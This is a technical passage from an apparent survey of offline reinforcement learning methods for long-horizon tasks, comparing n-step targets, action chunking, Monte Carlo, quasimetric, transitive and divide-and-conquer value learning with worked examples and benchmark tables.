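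The damage depends on where the wrong steps fall. Suppose the recorded agent steps left with the same small probability everywhere, whatever it did before. The table shows how far the start appears to be from the goal if training fits the average target. It also shows how much the endpoint varies among segments that begin with the same action.

| $n$ | Distance, 1% wrong steps | Spread, 1% | Distance, 10% wrong steps | Spread, 10% |
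|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 1,016 | 0.4 | 1,190 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1,019 | 0.9 | 1,235 | 2.6 |
| 64 | 1,020 | 1.6 | 1,245 | 4.8 |

Most of the bias appears by $n=5$, and it does little harm because it stretches every distance by the same factor and so preserves the order of the positions. The spread of the targets, however, keeps growing with $n$. A first step to the right and a first step to the left lead to end points only 2 units apart on average, and at $n=64$ with 10% wrong steps, the noise in a single target is more than twice that difference. Averaging over many samples removes this noise, but a robot with continuous joint angles rarely has many samples of the same state and action.

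The bias changes the policy when bad steps follow one first action more often than another, as in the three-segment example. This is likely in datasets that mix good and careless behaviour.

In *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments*, Kang and Kwon (2026) trained two $n$-step methods on the large ant maze, first with clean data and then with noisy exploratory data. Both did worse with the noisy data, but performance dropped much more for the method with a flow-matching policy than for the one with a Gaussian policy. They argue that an expressive policy reproduces every kind of recorded action, including those that succeeded only by luck.

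Kang and Kwon's remedy is a critic that predicts the whole distribution of returns, and a score that gives low returns more weight. With $\delta = 1$, the idealized score is the expected value of the lower of two random draws from the distribution. The agent samples several actions and takes the one with the highest score. They report better results than strong baselines on more than 40 tasks, with the largest gains on long horizons and noisy data. However, returns may vary widely only because different recorded agents continued differently after the same good action. The score then penalizes the action for behaviour that the new policy would not copy.

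### Results with plain n-step targets

In *Horizon Reduction*, Park and colleagues gave SAC+BC an $n$-step target, which bootstraps from the current policy's action at $s_{t+n}$, and changed nothing else. On many of the tasks, the $n$-step version improved faster with more data and reached higher final performance. On the eight-cube task, only methods that also split the policy into subgoals made progress.

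The implementation has to handle segments that run past the end of a trajectory or past the goal. If the goal lies inside the segment, the reward sum has to stop there, or the target will include penalties for steps the agent took after reaching the goal.

Park and colleagues point out that $n$-step methods rely on recorded trajectories being nearly optimal over short stretches. Their scripted robots mostly satisfy this, because each arm moves fairly directly to a randomly chosen block. Song and colleagues tested an $n$-step version of flow Q-learning (FQL), which trains a one-step critic and a flow-based policy, on the smaller, standard OGBench datasets. The $n$-step version had a lower average success rate than the original, at 35% compared with 38% on manipulation tasks and 24% compared with 49% in the mazes.

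### Letting the critic rate whole action sequences

The bias arises because the critic credits the first action with rewards that later actions earned. Li, Zhou and Levine's Q-chunking (2025) removes the mismatch by giving the critic all $h$ actions as input. The target for a sequence, or chunk, is

$$Q(s_t, a_t,\dots,a_{t+h-1}) \;\leftarrow\; \sum_{i=0}^{h-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^h \bar Q(s_{t+h}, a'_{t+h},\dots,a'_{t+2h-1}),$$

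where the actions on the right come from the policy. In the three-segment example, "right, left, right" now has its own value of $-12$, and "right, right, right" has $-10$. The bad continuation no longer counts against the good one. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the $n$-step bias as eliminated for this reason.

That is true if the same actions always have the same result. Suppose instead that one of two doors opens at random after the agent's first step, and the recorded agent always looked before it chose. Every recorded "forward, left" chunk succeeded, because the agent went left only when the left door was open. The critic learns that the chunk always works, but an agent that commits to it in advance would hit a closed door half the time.

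A chunked policy outputs $h$ actions at once and executes them without observing the state in between. A common recipe uses $h=5$ and first trains a flow-matching policy to imitate recorded chunks. It then trains a second network to output a chunk in a single pass, with an objective that rewards high $Q$ and penalizes distance from the imitation policy's chunk. For a humanoid with 21 joints, each five-action chunk has 105 numbers.

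### Chunk-guided Q-learning

According to Song and colleagues, accumulated error grows like $1/(1-\gamma)$ with one-step targets and like $1/(1-\gamma^h)$ with chunks of $h$ actions. At $\gamma = 0.999$ and $h=5$, these factors are 1,000 and about 200. However, the best policy restricted to fixed action sequences can never beat the best policy that reacts at every step, so even a perfectly trained chunked critic may undervalue a state.

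Chunk-guided Q-learning tries to get both benefits. It trains a chunked critic $Q_c$ separately and adds a term to the ordinary one-step loss that pulls the one-step critic towards it:

$$L = L_{\text{TD}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell^2_\kappa\big(Q_c(s_t,a_t,\dots,a_{t+h-1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)\big)\right].$$

The expectile loss $\ell^2_\kappa$ comes from IQL. The same first action appears in many recorded chunks, and the asymmetric loss makes the one-step critic follow the better chunks. The asymmetry hardly mattered on the two-cube task, where $\kappa = 0.5$ did about as well as higher settings.

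The coefficient $\beta$ matters much more, and Song and colleagues' error bound shows why. Leaving out an interaction term, the mean squared error of the guided critic is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{(1+\beta)^2-\gamma^2} + \frac{\beta^2\,\lVert Q^*-Q_c\rVert^2}{(1+\beta-\gamma)^2}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.999$, one-step learning alone has a typical error of about $22\sigma$. With $\beta = 0.001$, the noise part falls to $16\sigma$, but the critic takes on half of the chunked critic's error. With $\beta = 0.01$, the noise part falls below $7\sigma$, but the critic takes on 91% of the chunked critic's error. So at high discount factors, even a very small $\beta$ makes the one-step critic nearly a copy of the chunked critic. In Song and colleagues' tests on two cubes, an intermediate $\beta$ did better than low or high settings.

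The table gives their average success rates in percent, for training without new interaction:

| Tasks | One-step | $n$-step | Q-chunking | Chunk-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cubes | 10 | 23 | 83 | 94 |
| Four cubes | 17 | 36 | 45 | 82 |
| Nine-button puzzle | 100 | 98 | 63 | 99 |
| All manipulation tasks | 38 | 35 | 57 | 76 |
| Large ant maze | 79 | 47 | 20 | 67 |
| Medium humanoid maze | 58 | 23 | 4 | 34 |
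| All mazes | 49 | 24 | 8 | 35 |

Action chunks help a robot arm a lot but hurt a walking robot badly. Song and colleagues attribute this to walking's need for constant correction, which makes the chunked policy hard to learn. This makes its critic unreliable, they say, and the guidance passes the errors on. Decoupled Q-chunking, which they also tested, uses longer chunks in the critic than in the policy. Tuning selected a policy that chooses one action at a time on every maze, and the method averaged 58% across the mazes, including 93% in the medium humanoid maze. For walking robots, it seems better to shorten the critic's chain of updates and leave the policy free to react.

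### Adaptive chunk lengths

A fixed chunk length is a compromise because the suitable length depends on the state. An ant can commit to ten actions in a straight corridor but not at a corner. *ACSAC* (2026) notes that committing to a long chunk in the wrong state can take the agent off the route to the goal.

Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning*, use the critic to choose the chunk length. Their critic is a transformer that takes the state and a chunk of up to ten actions, and outputs a value for the first action alone, for the first two, and so on. Each value has its own multi-step target, which bootstraps from a state value. During training, the agent samples a length, with higher-valued lengths more likely. During evaluation, it uses the length with the highest value.

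In a deterministic environment, adding one action to a chunk raises its value only if that action is better than the one the policy would choose after observing the new state. This cannot happen if the policy is optimal. Longer chunks do better because learned policies are imperfect, and a policy that samples a new action at every step tends to jitter.

After offline training and then a million steps of practice, adaptive lengths beat fixed-length Q-chunking in all six OGBench environments:

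| Environment | Q-chunking | Adaptive lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Giant ant maze | 47 | 72 |
| Medium humanoid maze | 32 | 82 |
| Ant playing football | 67 | 84 |
| Three cubes | 57 | 67 |
| Four cubes | 33 | 52 |
| 16-button puzzle | 38 | 90 |

Before the practice phase, the adaptive method was clearly ahead only in the humanoid maze, where it scored 45% against 15%. At football it scored 0% against 10%. Most of its gain therefore came from collecting better experience during practice, which an agent limited to a fixed dataset can't do.

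### Whether the shorter horizon is what helps

In imitation learning, where there is no value function, people often explain the success of action chunks by the shorter horizon, because a policy that decides once every ten steps has a tenth as many chances to go wrong. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested this explanation with delayed policies. These policies decide at every step, so their horizon is not shortened, but they base each action on what the robot saw several steps earlier.

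On 90 robot manipulation tasks from the Libero benchmark, a single-step policy succeeded 68.9% of the time, a chunked policy 89.2%, and a delayed policy, which acts on old observations, 94.0%. Old observations help partly because human demonstrators pause, for example before pulling a drawer, and a policy that sees only the present can't tell how long the pause has lasted. Old observations also come from before the robot's latest mistakes. Delay alone wasn't enough on the harder Robomimic tasks. When the task was to hang up a tool, the chunked policy succeeded 75.2% of the time and the delayed policy 51.6%. Picking the delay at random at every step raised the delayed policy's success rate to 71.8%, and Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunked policy acts like an ensemble of policies with different delays.

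These experiments involve no value function, so they provide no evidence about error accumulation in value learning. The horizon in imitation is the number of decisions at which the policy can drift off course, whereas in TD learning it is the number of bootstrapped updates. A delayed policy with a one-step critic would still have 1,000 of these updates in the corridor.

The result complicates comparisons like the one between Q-chunking and one-step learning, because the chunked agent also has a better underlying imitation policy. Chunk-guided Q-learning is a cleaner test because it extracts a single-step policy in the same way as the one-step baseline and differs only in how the critic is trained. Its rise from 38% to 76% on manipulation tasks must therefore come from the values.

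### Charging one step per jump

Ahn and colleagues shorten the chain for a value function that takes no actions as input. Their option-aware value learning treats $n$ recorded steps as one jump. The jump ends after $n$ steps or on reaching the goal, in a state written $s^\Omega$, and the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell^2_\kappa\big(r(s^\Omega,g) + \gamma \bar V(s^\Omega,g) - V(s,g)\big)\right].$$

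Each jump carries a penalty of 1, however many steps it contains, and training discounts once per jump. Up to a constant factor, the resulting target is an ordinary $n$-step target with the higher discount factor $\gamma^{1/n}$, so the method both shortens the chain of updates and strengthens the signal.

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the ordinary value at a subgoal 100 steps closer to the goal is only 0.007 higher than at the start of the corridor. With 20-step jumps, the difference is 3.1. In the previous section's test, a higher discount factor alone brought no such benefit, so most of the improvement must come from the shorter chain.

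The expectile loss also reduces the harm from bad recorded actions. It pulls the value of a state towards the recorded segments that got furthest, so a segment that wandered affects the estimate less than it would in an average. In a random environment, the loss also favours lucky segments, as it always does in IQL's action-free variant.

Ahn and colleagues use these values only to train HIQL's upper policy. In the giant humanoid maze, success rose from 3% to 79% with short recorded trips and from 12% to 92% with longer ones. In the giant point maze with short trips, it rose from 0% to 52%. Gains were small where HIQL already did well and on manipulation from camera images, where success with three cubes rose from 23% to 26%. The tasks with trajectories longer than 1,000 steps were all mazes.

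Ahn and colleagues varied $n$ from 1 to 20. The order-consistency ratio generally rose with $n$ and then fell, which they attributed to a loss of information. In the corridor, with perfect data and $n=20$, a jump reaches the goal from any position within 20 steps of it, so all those positions have the value 0. The next 20 positions all have the value $-1$, and so on. Within each group of 20, the values don't distinguish positions closer to the goal from those further away, so the subgoals have to be further apart than one jump. They are in all of Ahn and colleagues' settings. In most ant mazes, subgoals are 25 steps apart and jumps are 5 steps long, while for the humanoid the distances are 100 and 20 steps.

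### Using recorded segments as bounds

An $n$-step target trains the critic to set an action's value equal to the return the recorded agent got, but that return is only a lower bound on the optimal value. Long-horizon Q-learning, by Abraham and colleagues, keeps the one-step target and uses longer segments only to enforce this bound.

Take a recorded segment of $L$ steps, and write $G_{k:\ell}$ for the discounted rewards between steps $k$ and $\ell$. Let $a^*_k$ be the current policy's action at $s_k$. The lower-bound penalty applies when a recorded action's value is below what the segment went on to achieve:

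$$\left[\,G_{k:\ell} + \gamma^{\ell-k}\bar Q(s_\ell,a^*_\ell) - Q(s_k,a_k)\right]_+^2.$$

The bracket $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The upper-bound penalty applies when a later value is so high that reaching it along the recorded path would beat acting optimally from an earlier state:

$$\left[\,G_{i:k} + \gamma^{k-i}Q(s_k,a_k) - \bar Q(s_i,a^*_i)\right]_+^2.$$

In the three-segment example, the recorded "right, left, right" gives a lower bound of $-12$ for going right. If the critic already has the correct value of $-10$, there is no penalty, whereas a 3-step target would lower the value to $-12$. If the critic has $-15$, the penalty is $3^2 = 9$ and pushes the value up. The upper bound corrects later values. If the segment ends in a state 9 steps from the goal and the critic wrongly values the recorded action there at $-4$, adding the reward of $-3$ along the path would make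 the first state worth $-7$. The critic's estimate for the first state is $-10$, so the upper-bound penalty is also 9, and it pushes the later value down.

Each training step works as follows:

1. Sample recorded segments, by default 128 of 8 steps each.
2. Compute $Q$ for every recorded action and, with the target network, for the policy's action at every state.
3. Compute the one-step TD loss for every step.
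4. Average the lower-bound penalties over all states at least two steps ahead, and the upper-bound penalties over the current state and the earlier ones.
5. Add the penalties to the TD loss with weight 1, update the critic, and move the target network.

Long-horizon Q-learning slows training by only about 5%, because it uses network outputs that one-step learning already computes. An older method based on similar inequalities, He and colleagues' optimality tightening (2016), needs two to four times as many evaluations. Abraham and colleagues adapted optimality tightening to continuous actions, and their version averaged 10% on four groups of tasks, against 39% for long-horizon Q-learning.

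Small one-step errors are easier to detect with a bound that spans many steps. Suppose that every update in the corridor is 0.1 too low, with no discounting. The start then has a value of $-1{,}100$, and the position 64 steps further on has a value of $-1{,}029.6$. The 64-step lower bound on the start's value is $-64 - 1{,}029.6 = -1{,}093.6$. The start's value is 6.4 below this bound, which is the sum of 64 one-step errors of 0.1.

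In the same example, the method misses a steady upward bias like the one Thrun and Schwartz described. If every update is 0.1 too *high*, the start has a value of $-900$ and the later position $-842.4$. The lower bound for the start is $-906.4$, which it already satisfies. The upper-bound penalty is also zero, because it tests the same inequality from the other side. The penalties catch an overestimate only when it is high relative to the values of earlier states. Even so, the method stopped the runaway values that one-step TD produced in the giant humanoid maze. Abraham and colleagues say they don't yet know how much each penalty contributes to this.

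### The comparison in the giant humanoid maze

For their hardest test, Abraham and colleagues used 100 million recorded transitions, then let the agents practise for a million steps. Every method chose the best of 16 actions proposed by the same kind of imitation policy. The score is the average success over five fixed goals:

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| One-step TD | 0.0% |
| 4-step | 38.4% |
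| 8-step | 26.4% |
| 16-step | 13.6% |
| 64-step | 6.1% |
| Long-horizon Q-learning, segments of 64 steps | 75.7% |

This is the clearest measurement of the trade-off in $n$. Four-step targets did much better than one-step targets, but each further doubling of $n$ lowered performance, although the maze takes up to about 3,000 steps. The four-step agent succeeded 98.7% of the time on one goal and under 8% on two others. Long-horizon Q-learning learned from 64-step segments without this decline. Its success rate on its weakest goal was 31.3%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 58%.

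One-step TD's result of zero may overstate its weakness. All methods used batches of 8,192 transitions so that each update used the same amount of data, and Abraham and colleagues found elsewhere that larger batches often hurt one-step TD.

On their other OGBench tasks, with 8-step segments, the same method raised average success for this type of policy from 48.6% to 71.2%, while plain 8-step targets reached 54.5%. Eight-step targets were best at joining up long routes in the giant ant maze, where success rose from 0.1% to 37.5%. On the three-cube tasks, which require combining parts of separate recordings, 8-step targets cut success from 11.1% to 0.7%. Adding the penalties to action chunks raised the average from 52.9% to 61.4%. When Abraham and colleagues set both penalties to zero but kept sampling whole segments, performance dropped substantially, so the sampling doesn't explain the gains.

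### Bias when outcomes are random

The inequalities hold on average, but each penalty is computed from a single recording. Suppose that an action leads to a return of $-10$ or $-20$ with equal probability, so its true value is $-15$. When the recorded return is $-10$, the true value appears to violate the lower bound by 5, and the penalty pushes the estimate up. When the recorded return is $-20$, no penalty pushes it down. With equal weights on the TD loss and the penalty, the estimate settles at about $-13.3$.

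Abraham and colleagues prove that the expected size of such false penalties stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the segment's length. The limit is very loose. With rewards of $-1$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, the bound on the probability of a false violation is above 99.999%, which makes it practically uninformative. Their experiment is more informative. They added random noise to the motor commands and collected new data at each noise level, and long-horizon Q-learning matched or beat one-step TD at every level. Such noise tends to average out over many steps, though, so the test is weaker evidence for environments where one random event decides the outcome.

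### How to choose n

How well multi-step targets work depends more on the quality of the recorded segments than on the length of the task. On Robomimic demonstrations from human operators, 8-step targets took an agent with a Gaussian policy from 5% to 87.5%, about as good as long-horizon Q-learning. In the giant humanoid maze, where the recorded agents wander between random places, 8 steps were too many.

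Measuring how far the recorded agent typically gets in $n$ steps, for several values of $n$, can suggest a starting value. As long as the distance grows in proportion to $n$, the segments are fairly direct. Once it grows more slowly, longer targets will mostly build the agent's detours into the critic's value estimates. A random walk covers a distance of only about $\sqrt n$ in $n$ steps, so a plain $n$-step target is a poor choice for such data at any length.

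A reasonable way to choose $n$ is to start at about 5 and keep doubling it, retraining the value function each time and keeping the policy extraction fixed. Order consistency is a better guide than TD error, provided that the compared states are more than $n$ steps apart. It should rise while shorter chains are helping, then flatten or fall. If the policy chooses subgoals, their spacing sets an upper limit on $n$. The length of the recorded trajectories also limits $n$, and this limit can be low in datasets of short trajectories.

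Even the best $n$ may leave a long chain of updates. Four-step targets, for example, leave about 750 updates in a 3,000-step maze. A different method is then needed, and the choice depends on the data and the robot. For an arm in a nearly deterministic setting, a chunked critic is a good first choice. For a walking robot, the policy should still choose one action at a time, and training should use long segments through jumps or inequality penalties. Divide-and-conquer methods avoid step-by-step updates altogether.

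## Learning values without step-by-step updates

Some methods learn the value of a goal 1,000 steps away without a chain of bootstrapped updates, and others need a chain of only about ten. Each lacks an ability that one-step TD learning has, such as joining trajectories or handling random outcomes.

### Values from observed outcomes

Monte Carlo distance regression takes two states from one recorded trajectory, the second $m$ steps after the first, and trains the value of getting from the first to the second on that number of steps:

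$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q(s_t,a_t,s_{t+m}) - \gamma^{m}\right)^2\right].$$

The regression target contains no value estimate, so errors can't accumulate. Park and colleagues describe the method as simple, stable and often surprisingly good. They also note that it is biased if the environment or the agent that collected the data behaves randomly, because it counts only trajectories that reached the goal. Suppose that a risky jump puts the agent 10 steps from the goal once in 100 tries and otherwise drops it into a pit. At $\gamma = 0.999$ the jump is worth about 0.01, but the regression learns 0.99 because it leaves out the 99 falls. The agent therefore chooses the jump over a safe walk of 100 steps, which is worth 0.90.

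Contrastive reinforcement learning does count the failures. It trains a classifier to tell a later state of the same trajectory from a random state in the dataset. With equal numbers of both, the best possible classifier outputs

$$\log\frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)},$$

where $p(g \mid s,a)$ measures how often the recorded agent went on to $g$ after taking action $a$. This is a property of the recorded agent, and it can rank routes badly. Suppose that the agent wandered off a 1,000-step route with probability 1% at each step, but always completed a 1,200-step route. Its own values for the two routes are 0.00002 and 0.30, although the shorter one is better for an agent that stays on it.

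The logarithm helps with distant goals. If the recorded agent moved at random, the classifier's odds for a step to the right are about 9% higher than for a step to the left at $\gamma = 0.999$, whatever the distance to the goal. But a random mover almost never covers a distance of 1,000 steps in the time the sampling allows, so the network would have to extrapolate to the start of the corridor.

Both methods can stitch trajectories together only through the network's generalization. On the billion-transition datasets, distance regression still reached the goal in 79% of attempts in the giant humanoid maze, compared with 3% for one-step TD. Its success rate fell to 47% on the 20-button puzzle and 1% on the four-cube task. This is probably because the recorded humanoids walked fairly directly between places, while the recorded arms pressed buttons and moved blocks at random, so their routes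 between two arrangements contained many wasted moves.

### What robot and language-model systems use

Large robot and language-model systems can have far longer chains than the corridor, and several recent reports describe Monte Carlo targets.

*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence trains robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The tasks have time limits of 200 to 600 seconds and the arms receive 50 commands a second, so a chain of one-step updates could be 10,000 to 30,000 steps long. The reward is $-1$ per step until the task succeeds, with a large penalty for failure and no discounting. A value network learns to predict the number of remaining steps directly from recorded outcomes. Amin and colleagues concede that a Q-function trained to evaluate a policy other than the recorded one would be closer to optimal,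 but they found their estimator "simple and highly reliable".

They lose less than the corridor examples suggest because they can repeat the process. The robots make new attempts with the improved policy, and the value network also trains on those attempts, so its estimates move towards the improved policy's values. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method, which also uses human corrections, more than doubled successes per hour.

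*V-VLAPS* (2026) also uses Monte Carlo targets, to train a value network that guides a robot's search over action sequences in simulation. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure or running out of time. A value network trained on such data can end up predicting zero nearly everywhere, so the method rebalances the training set.

*ALOE* (2026) argues against this approach. Values learned this way from the data of many earlier policies and human operators reflect the average quality of past behaviour, which can be a poor guide to the current policy. ALOE's value function evaluates the current policy instead, and the method outperformed others on four real-world tasks, including phone assembly and laundry folding. Which approach works better on real robots is therefore still unsettled.

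For language models the argument for Monte Carlo is stronger. A common training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), lets the model write answers, rewards each complete answer, and uses a critic to estimate the expected reward after each token (a word or part of a word). It computes the advantage of a token from TD errors:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

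*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) explains that $\lambda$ sets the degree of bootstrapping. With $\gamma = \lambda = 1$ and a single reward $R$ at the end, the intermediate values cancel and $\hat A_t = R - V(s_t)$. A smaller $\lambda$ can reduce variance but makes the estimate more sensitive to critic error. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the estimate extends only about 20 tokens ahead on average before it relies on the critic. For a token 1,000 tokens before the end, the actual reward has a weight below $10^{-22}$, so nearly all the information about the outcome in the target has to come through a chain of estimates.

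*Le Critique* (2026) sets $\lambda = 1$ for both the critic's targets and the advantages, and advises against lower values because they bias training. With $\lambda = 1$, an inaccurate critic makes the policy update noisier but doesn't bias it, because $V(s_t)$ is the same whichever token comes next. High variance over long horizons, the usual objection to Monte Carlo, is also less of a problem here, because a single outcome of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25 whether the answer has 100 tokens or 10,000. The model can also generate new answers easily, so the outcomes reflect the current policy. *ProAct* (2026), which trains language-model agents on long tasks, even uses Monte Carlo estimates to lower the variance, because its learned critic was unstable.

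*Start Classifying* (2026) says that PPO critics typically learn from a bootstrapped target, while the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes targets both with and without bootstrapping. Many systems have no learned critic. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) says this is because critics are hard to train reliably.

Monte Carlo outcomes are also useful for checking a critic. *TPPO* (2026) samples several continuations from chosen points in an answer and compares their average reward with the critic's value at each point. With $\lambda = 1$, the difference between the advantages at two points is the negative of the difference between their values. If the critic's value rises from one point to the next but the average sampled reward falls, the critic ranks the two advantages in the wrong order.

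### Distances that obey the triangle inequality

In a deterministic environment, shortest distances obey the triangle inequality, which Opryshko and colleagues used to check learned distances for consistency:

$$d^*(s,g) \le d^*(s,w) + d^*(w,g).$$

A quasimetric is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality but can differ by direction, as it does for a robot that can jump off a ledge though not climb back up. Some methods build this structure into the network, so its outputs satisfy the inequality for any three states.

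Quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses such a network and no bootstrapped target. It maximizes the distances between randomly chosen states while limiting each recorded step to a length of at most 1. In the corridor, the distance from the start to the goal can't exceed the total length of the 1,000 steps between them, so maximizing it gives exactly 1,000.

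Local errors still add up. If the constraint holds only loosely and recorded steps have a length of 1.1, a 1,000-step distance can stretch to 1,100. Underestimates also spread: if the network wrongly puts the midpoint 10 steps from the start, the triangle inequality limits the distance from start to goal to at most 510. One-step TD could make the same mistake, but here the network can't represent the correct long distance until it corrects the underestimate.

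QRL does well in some mazes of moderate length. In Park and colleagues' tests on the standard large ant maze, it had a 67% success rate, compared with 37% for IQL and 85% for contrastive learning. On the longest tasks it almost never succeeded, with 3% in the giant humanoid maze and 0% on the puzzles.

### Predicting distant states

Another approach is to learn to predict the state the policy will reach several steps from now and estimate the value there. A horizon model is a generative model that samples a future state in one pass. A geometric horizon model samples a state a random number of steps ahead, without outputting that number. The universal horizon model, from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, takes the number of steps $n$ as an input.

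The model learns one-step prediction from recorded transitions. To learn to predict the state $n+1$ steps ahead, it starts from the recorded next state, usually picks an action there with the current policy, and samples a state $n$ steps later from a slowly updated copy of itself. That sample is the training target. The model therefore also bootstraps, and its errors are in predicted states.

The value target combines the recorded reward with the predicted reward and the $Q$-value at the sampled state. On the long tasks, the sampled horizons average about 10 steps before the method caps the longest ones, so the corridor would still need 100 updates or more. This target improves on plain $n$-step targets because its predicted states follow the current policy, which keeps the recorded agent's detours out of the target.

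The table gives average success rates in percent on OGBench tasks with one fixed goal. All the methods extract the policy in the same way.

| Tasks | One-step TD | Multi-step, recorded states | Multi-step, step-by-step model | Geometric horizon model | Universal horizon model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 standard tasks | 35 | 52 | 45 | 48 | 55 |
| 25 with noisy data | 23 | 23 | 32 | 38 | 39 |
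| 25 long tasks | 5 | 13 | 5 | 16 | 22 |
| Giant humanoid maze (5 of the long tasks) | 2 | 46 | 5 | 4 | 10 |

Horizon models help most where the recorded behaviour is poor. In the giant humanoid maze they perform much worse than recorded states, probably because a 21-joint body is hard to predict. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* names scarce data and limited model capacity as its main constraints.

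In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) instead run an ordinary one-step model for 64 to 512 steps. Each extra step replaces part of the bootstrapped value with predicted rewards, which they found reduces overestimation. The model's errors compound over these steps, so they stop a rollout when an ensemble of models disagrees too much. Their method was competitive with leading ones on 33 datasets and set new records on 7. These were general control benchmarks and didn't include OGBench's long goal-reaching tasks. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a 512-step rollout still leaves about 60% of the weight on the bootstrapped estimate.

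### Transitive RL

With a reward of 1 on arrival, $V^* = \gamma^{d^*}$, and the triangle inequality for distances becomes a statement about products:

$$V^*(s,g) \ge V^*(s,w)\,V^*(w,g).$$

The two sides are equal when $w$ lies on a shortest route. This suggests an update that joins two shorter routes:

$$V(s,g) \leftarrow \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s = g,\\ \gamma & \text{if one action leads from } s \text{ to } g,\\ \max_w V(s,w)\,V(w,g) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

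With a table of values, joining two shorter paths at an intermediate state is the Floyd–Warshall algorithm for shortest paths. In the corridor, the first sweep gives correct values for goals up to 2 steps away, the second for goals up to 4 steps away, and the tenth for goals up to 1,024 steps away. One-step updates would need about 1,000 sweeps to reach that distance.

With a network, the maximum over $w$ causes overestimation, as the maximum over actions does in Q-learning, but with many more candidates. All 999 positions between the start and the goal are equally good subgoals, which was the worst case in Thrun and Schwartz's analysis. If each learned distance has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one step, the best-looking of the 999 routes appears about 4.6 steps too short on average. The estimates of both halves of the route also already contain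 a similar bias from earlier updates. Outside the corridor, a single state with a greatly overestimated value can look like a shortcut between many pairs of states.

Earlier methods tried to limit this problem by either sampling a few candidate subgoals and taking the best or training a second network to propose one. In tests by Park and colleagues, neither approach scored above 2% on the three longest tasks.

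Transitive RL makes two changes. First, it considers as subgoals only states that the recorded agent visited between $s$ and $g$. A random state from the dataset is rarely on a good route, and finding the rare good ones would take such an aggressive maximum that training becomes unstable. Second, it replaces the maximum with IQL's expectile loss. Take a recorded trajectory that passes through $s$, $w$ and $g$ in that order, with recorded actions $a$ at $s$ and $b$ at $w$. The target is the product of the values of the two pieces, $y = \bar Q(s,a,w)\,\bar Q(w,b,g)$, and the loss is

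$$\mathbb{E}\left[\omega(s,g)\, D_\kappa\big(Q(s,a,g),\, y\big)\right],$$

where $D_\kappa$ is binary cross-entropy with more weight on underestimates. Training picks the subgoal $w$ at random. If either piece is at most one step long, the known value replaces the estimate. At $\kappa = 0.7$, the bias in the corridor example falls from 4.6 steps to about half a step per update.

The weight $\omega(s,g)$ can favour short segments, because the long ones depend on them. But Park and colleagues set the weight to 1 for all segments on the three longest tasks, so it did not affect those results.

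The method can find better routes than the recorded ones. Suppose one trajectory took 900 steps to reach the midpoint of the corridor and then 500 to reach the goal, while a second reached the midpoint in 500. The network can learn the faster first half from the second trajectory and use it to update the value of the whole route. But training takes its goals only from later states in the trajectory that contains the start, so the network has to generalize for pairs of start and goal that never appear in the same trajectory.

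After a million updates, Transitive RL reached 79% in the giant humanoid maze, 97% on the 20-button puzzle and 51% on the 24-button puzzle. One-step TD, trained on the same goals, reached 3%, 19% and 13%. In the maze, Transitive RL did no better than plain distance regression, so its advantage there can't come from the way it joins routes. The best $n$-step targets, with $n$ tuned for each task, matched Transitive RL on every task, so its main practical benefit is that it has no $n$ to tune.

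The method had the best average on ten standard environments, though it did worse than contrastive learning in the ant and humanoid mazes. Choosing subgoals at random made it much worse. The choice of expectile $\kappa$ mattered in the giant humanoid maze, but $\kappa = 0.5$, which only averages over recorded routes, was enough in two easier environments.

### DCRL: short segments before long ones

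Transitive RL picks segments and subgoals at random, so it often trains the value of a long segment on two parts whose values are still wrong. DCRL (divide-and-conquer reinforcement learning), by Jeon and Lee, trains in a fixed order. It splits a recorded segment at its midpoint and keeps halving the pieces until each is one step long. A 1,000-step segment gives a tree with 1,000 single steps and 999 merges in ten levels. Training then goes from the single steps up to the whole segment.

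Each merge trains on the product of its two halves, with no maximum or expectile:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{merge}} = \mathbb{E}\left[D\big(Q(s,a,g),\; Q(s,a,w)\,\bar Q(w,b,g)\big)\right],$$

where $w$ is now the midpoint of the segment from $s$ to $g$.

The first half uses the current network without passing gradients through it, and the second half uses the lagging copy. When Jeon and Lee used the current network for both halves, the values collapsed.

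This loss learns how long the recorded route was. Even if both halves are as short as possible, the whole may not be, because the midpoint may not lie between the two ends. An agent that walks straight from the kitchen to the attic and straight back down to the cellar has wasted no step on either leg, but the route from kitchen to cellar is still a bad one. DCRL therefore trains the same network with a propagation loss as well:

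$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prop}} = \mathbb{E}\left[D_\kappa\big(Q(s_t,a_t,g),\; \gamma^n \bar Q(s_{t+n},a_{t+n},g)\big)\right].$$

This is an ordinary $n$-step update with $\kappa = 0.7$, and its goals can come from other trajectories. It finds shorter routes by joining parts of different trajectories, while the merges provide values for long distances within a single trajectory.

DCRL keeps 128 trees in progress and draws each batch of 1,024 samples from all of them, because training on one tree at a time would fill each batch with nearly identical samples.

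Jeon and Lee compared the method with others on five long tasks. Each dataset has a billion transitions, except the one for four cubes, which has 100 million. SHARSA is a hierarchical method that picks subgoals before actions, and the others are flat.

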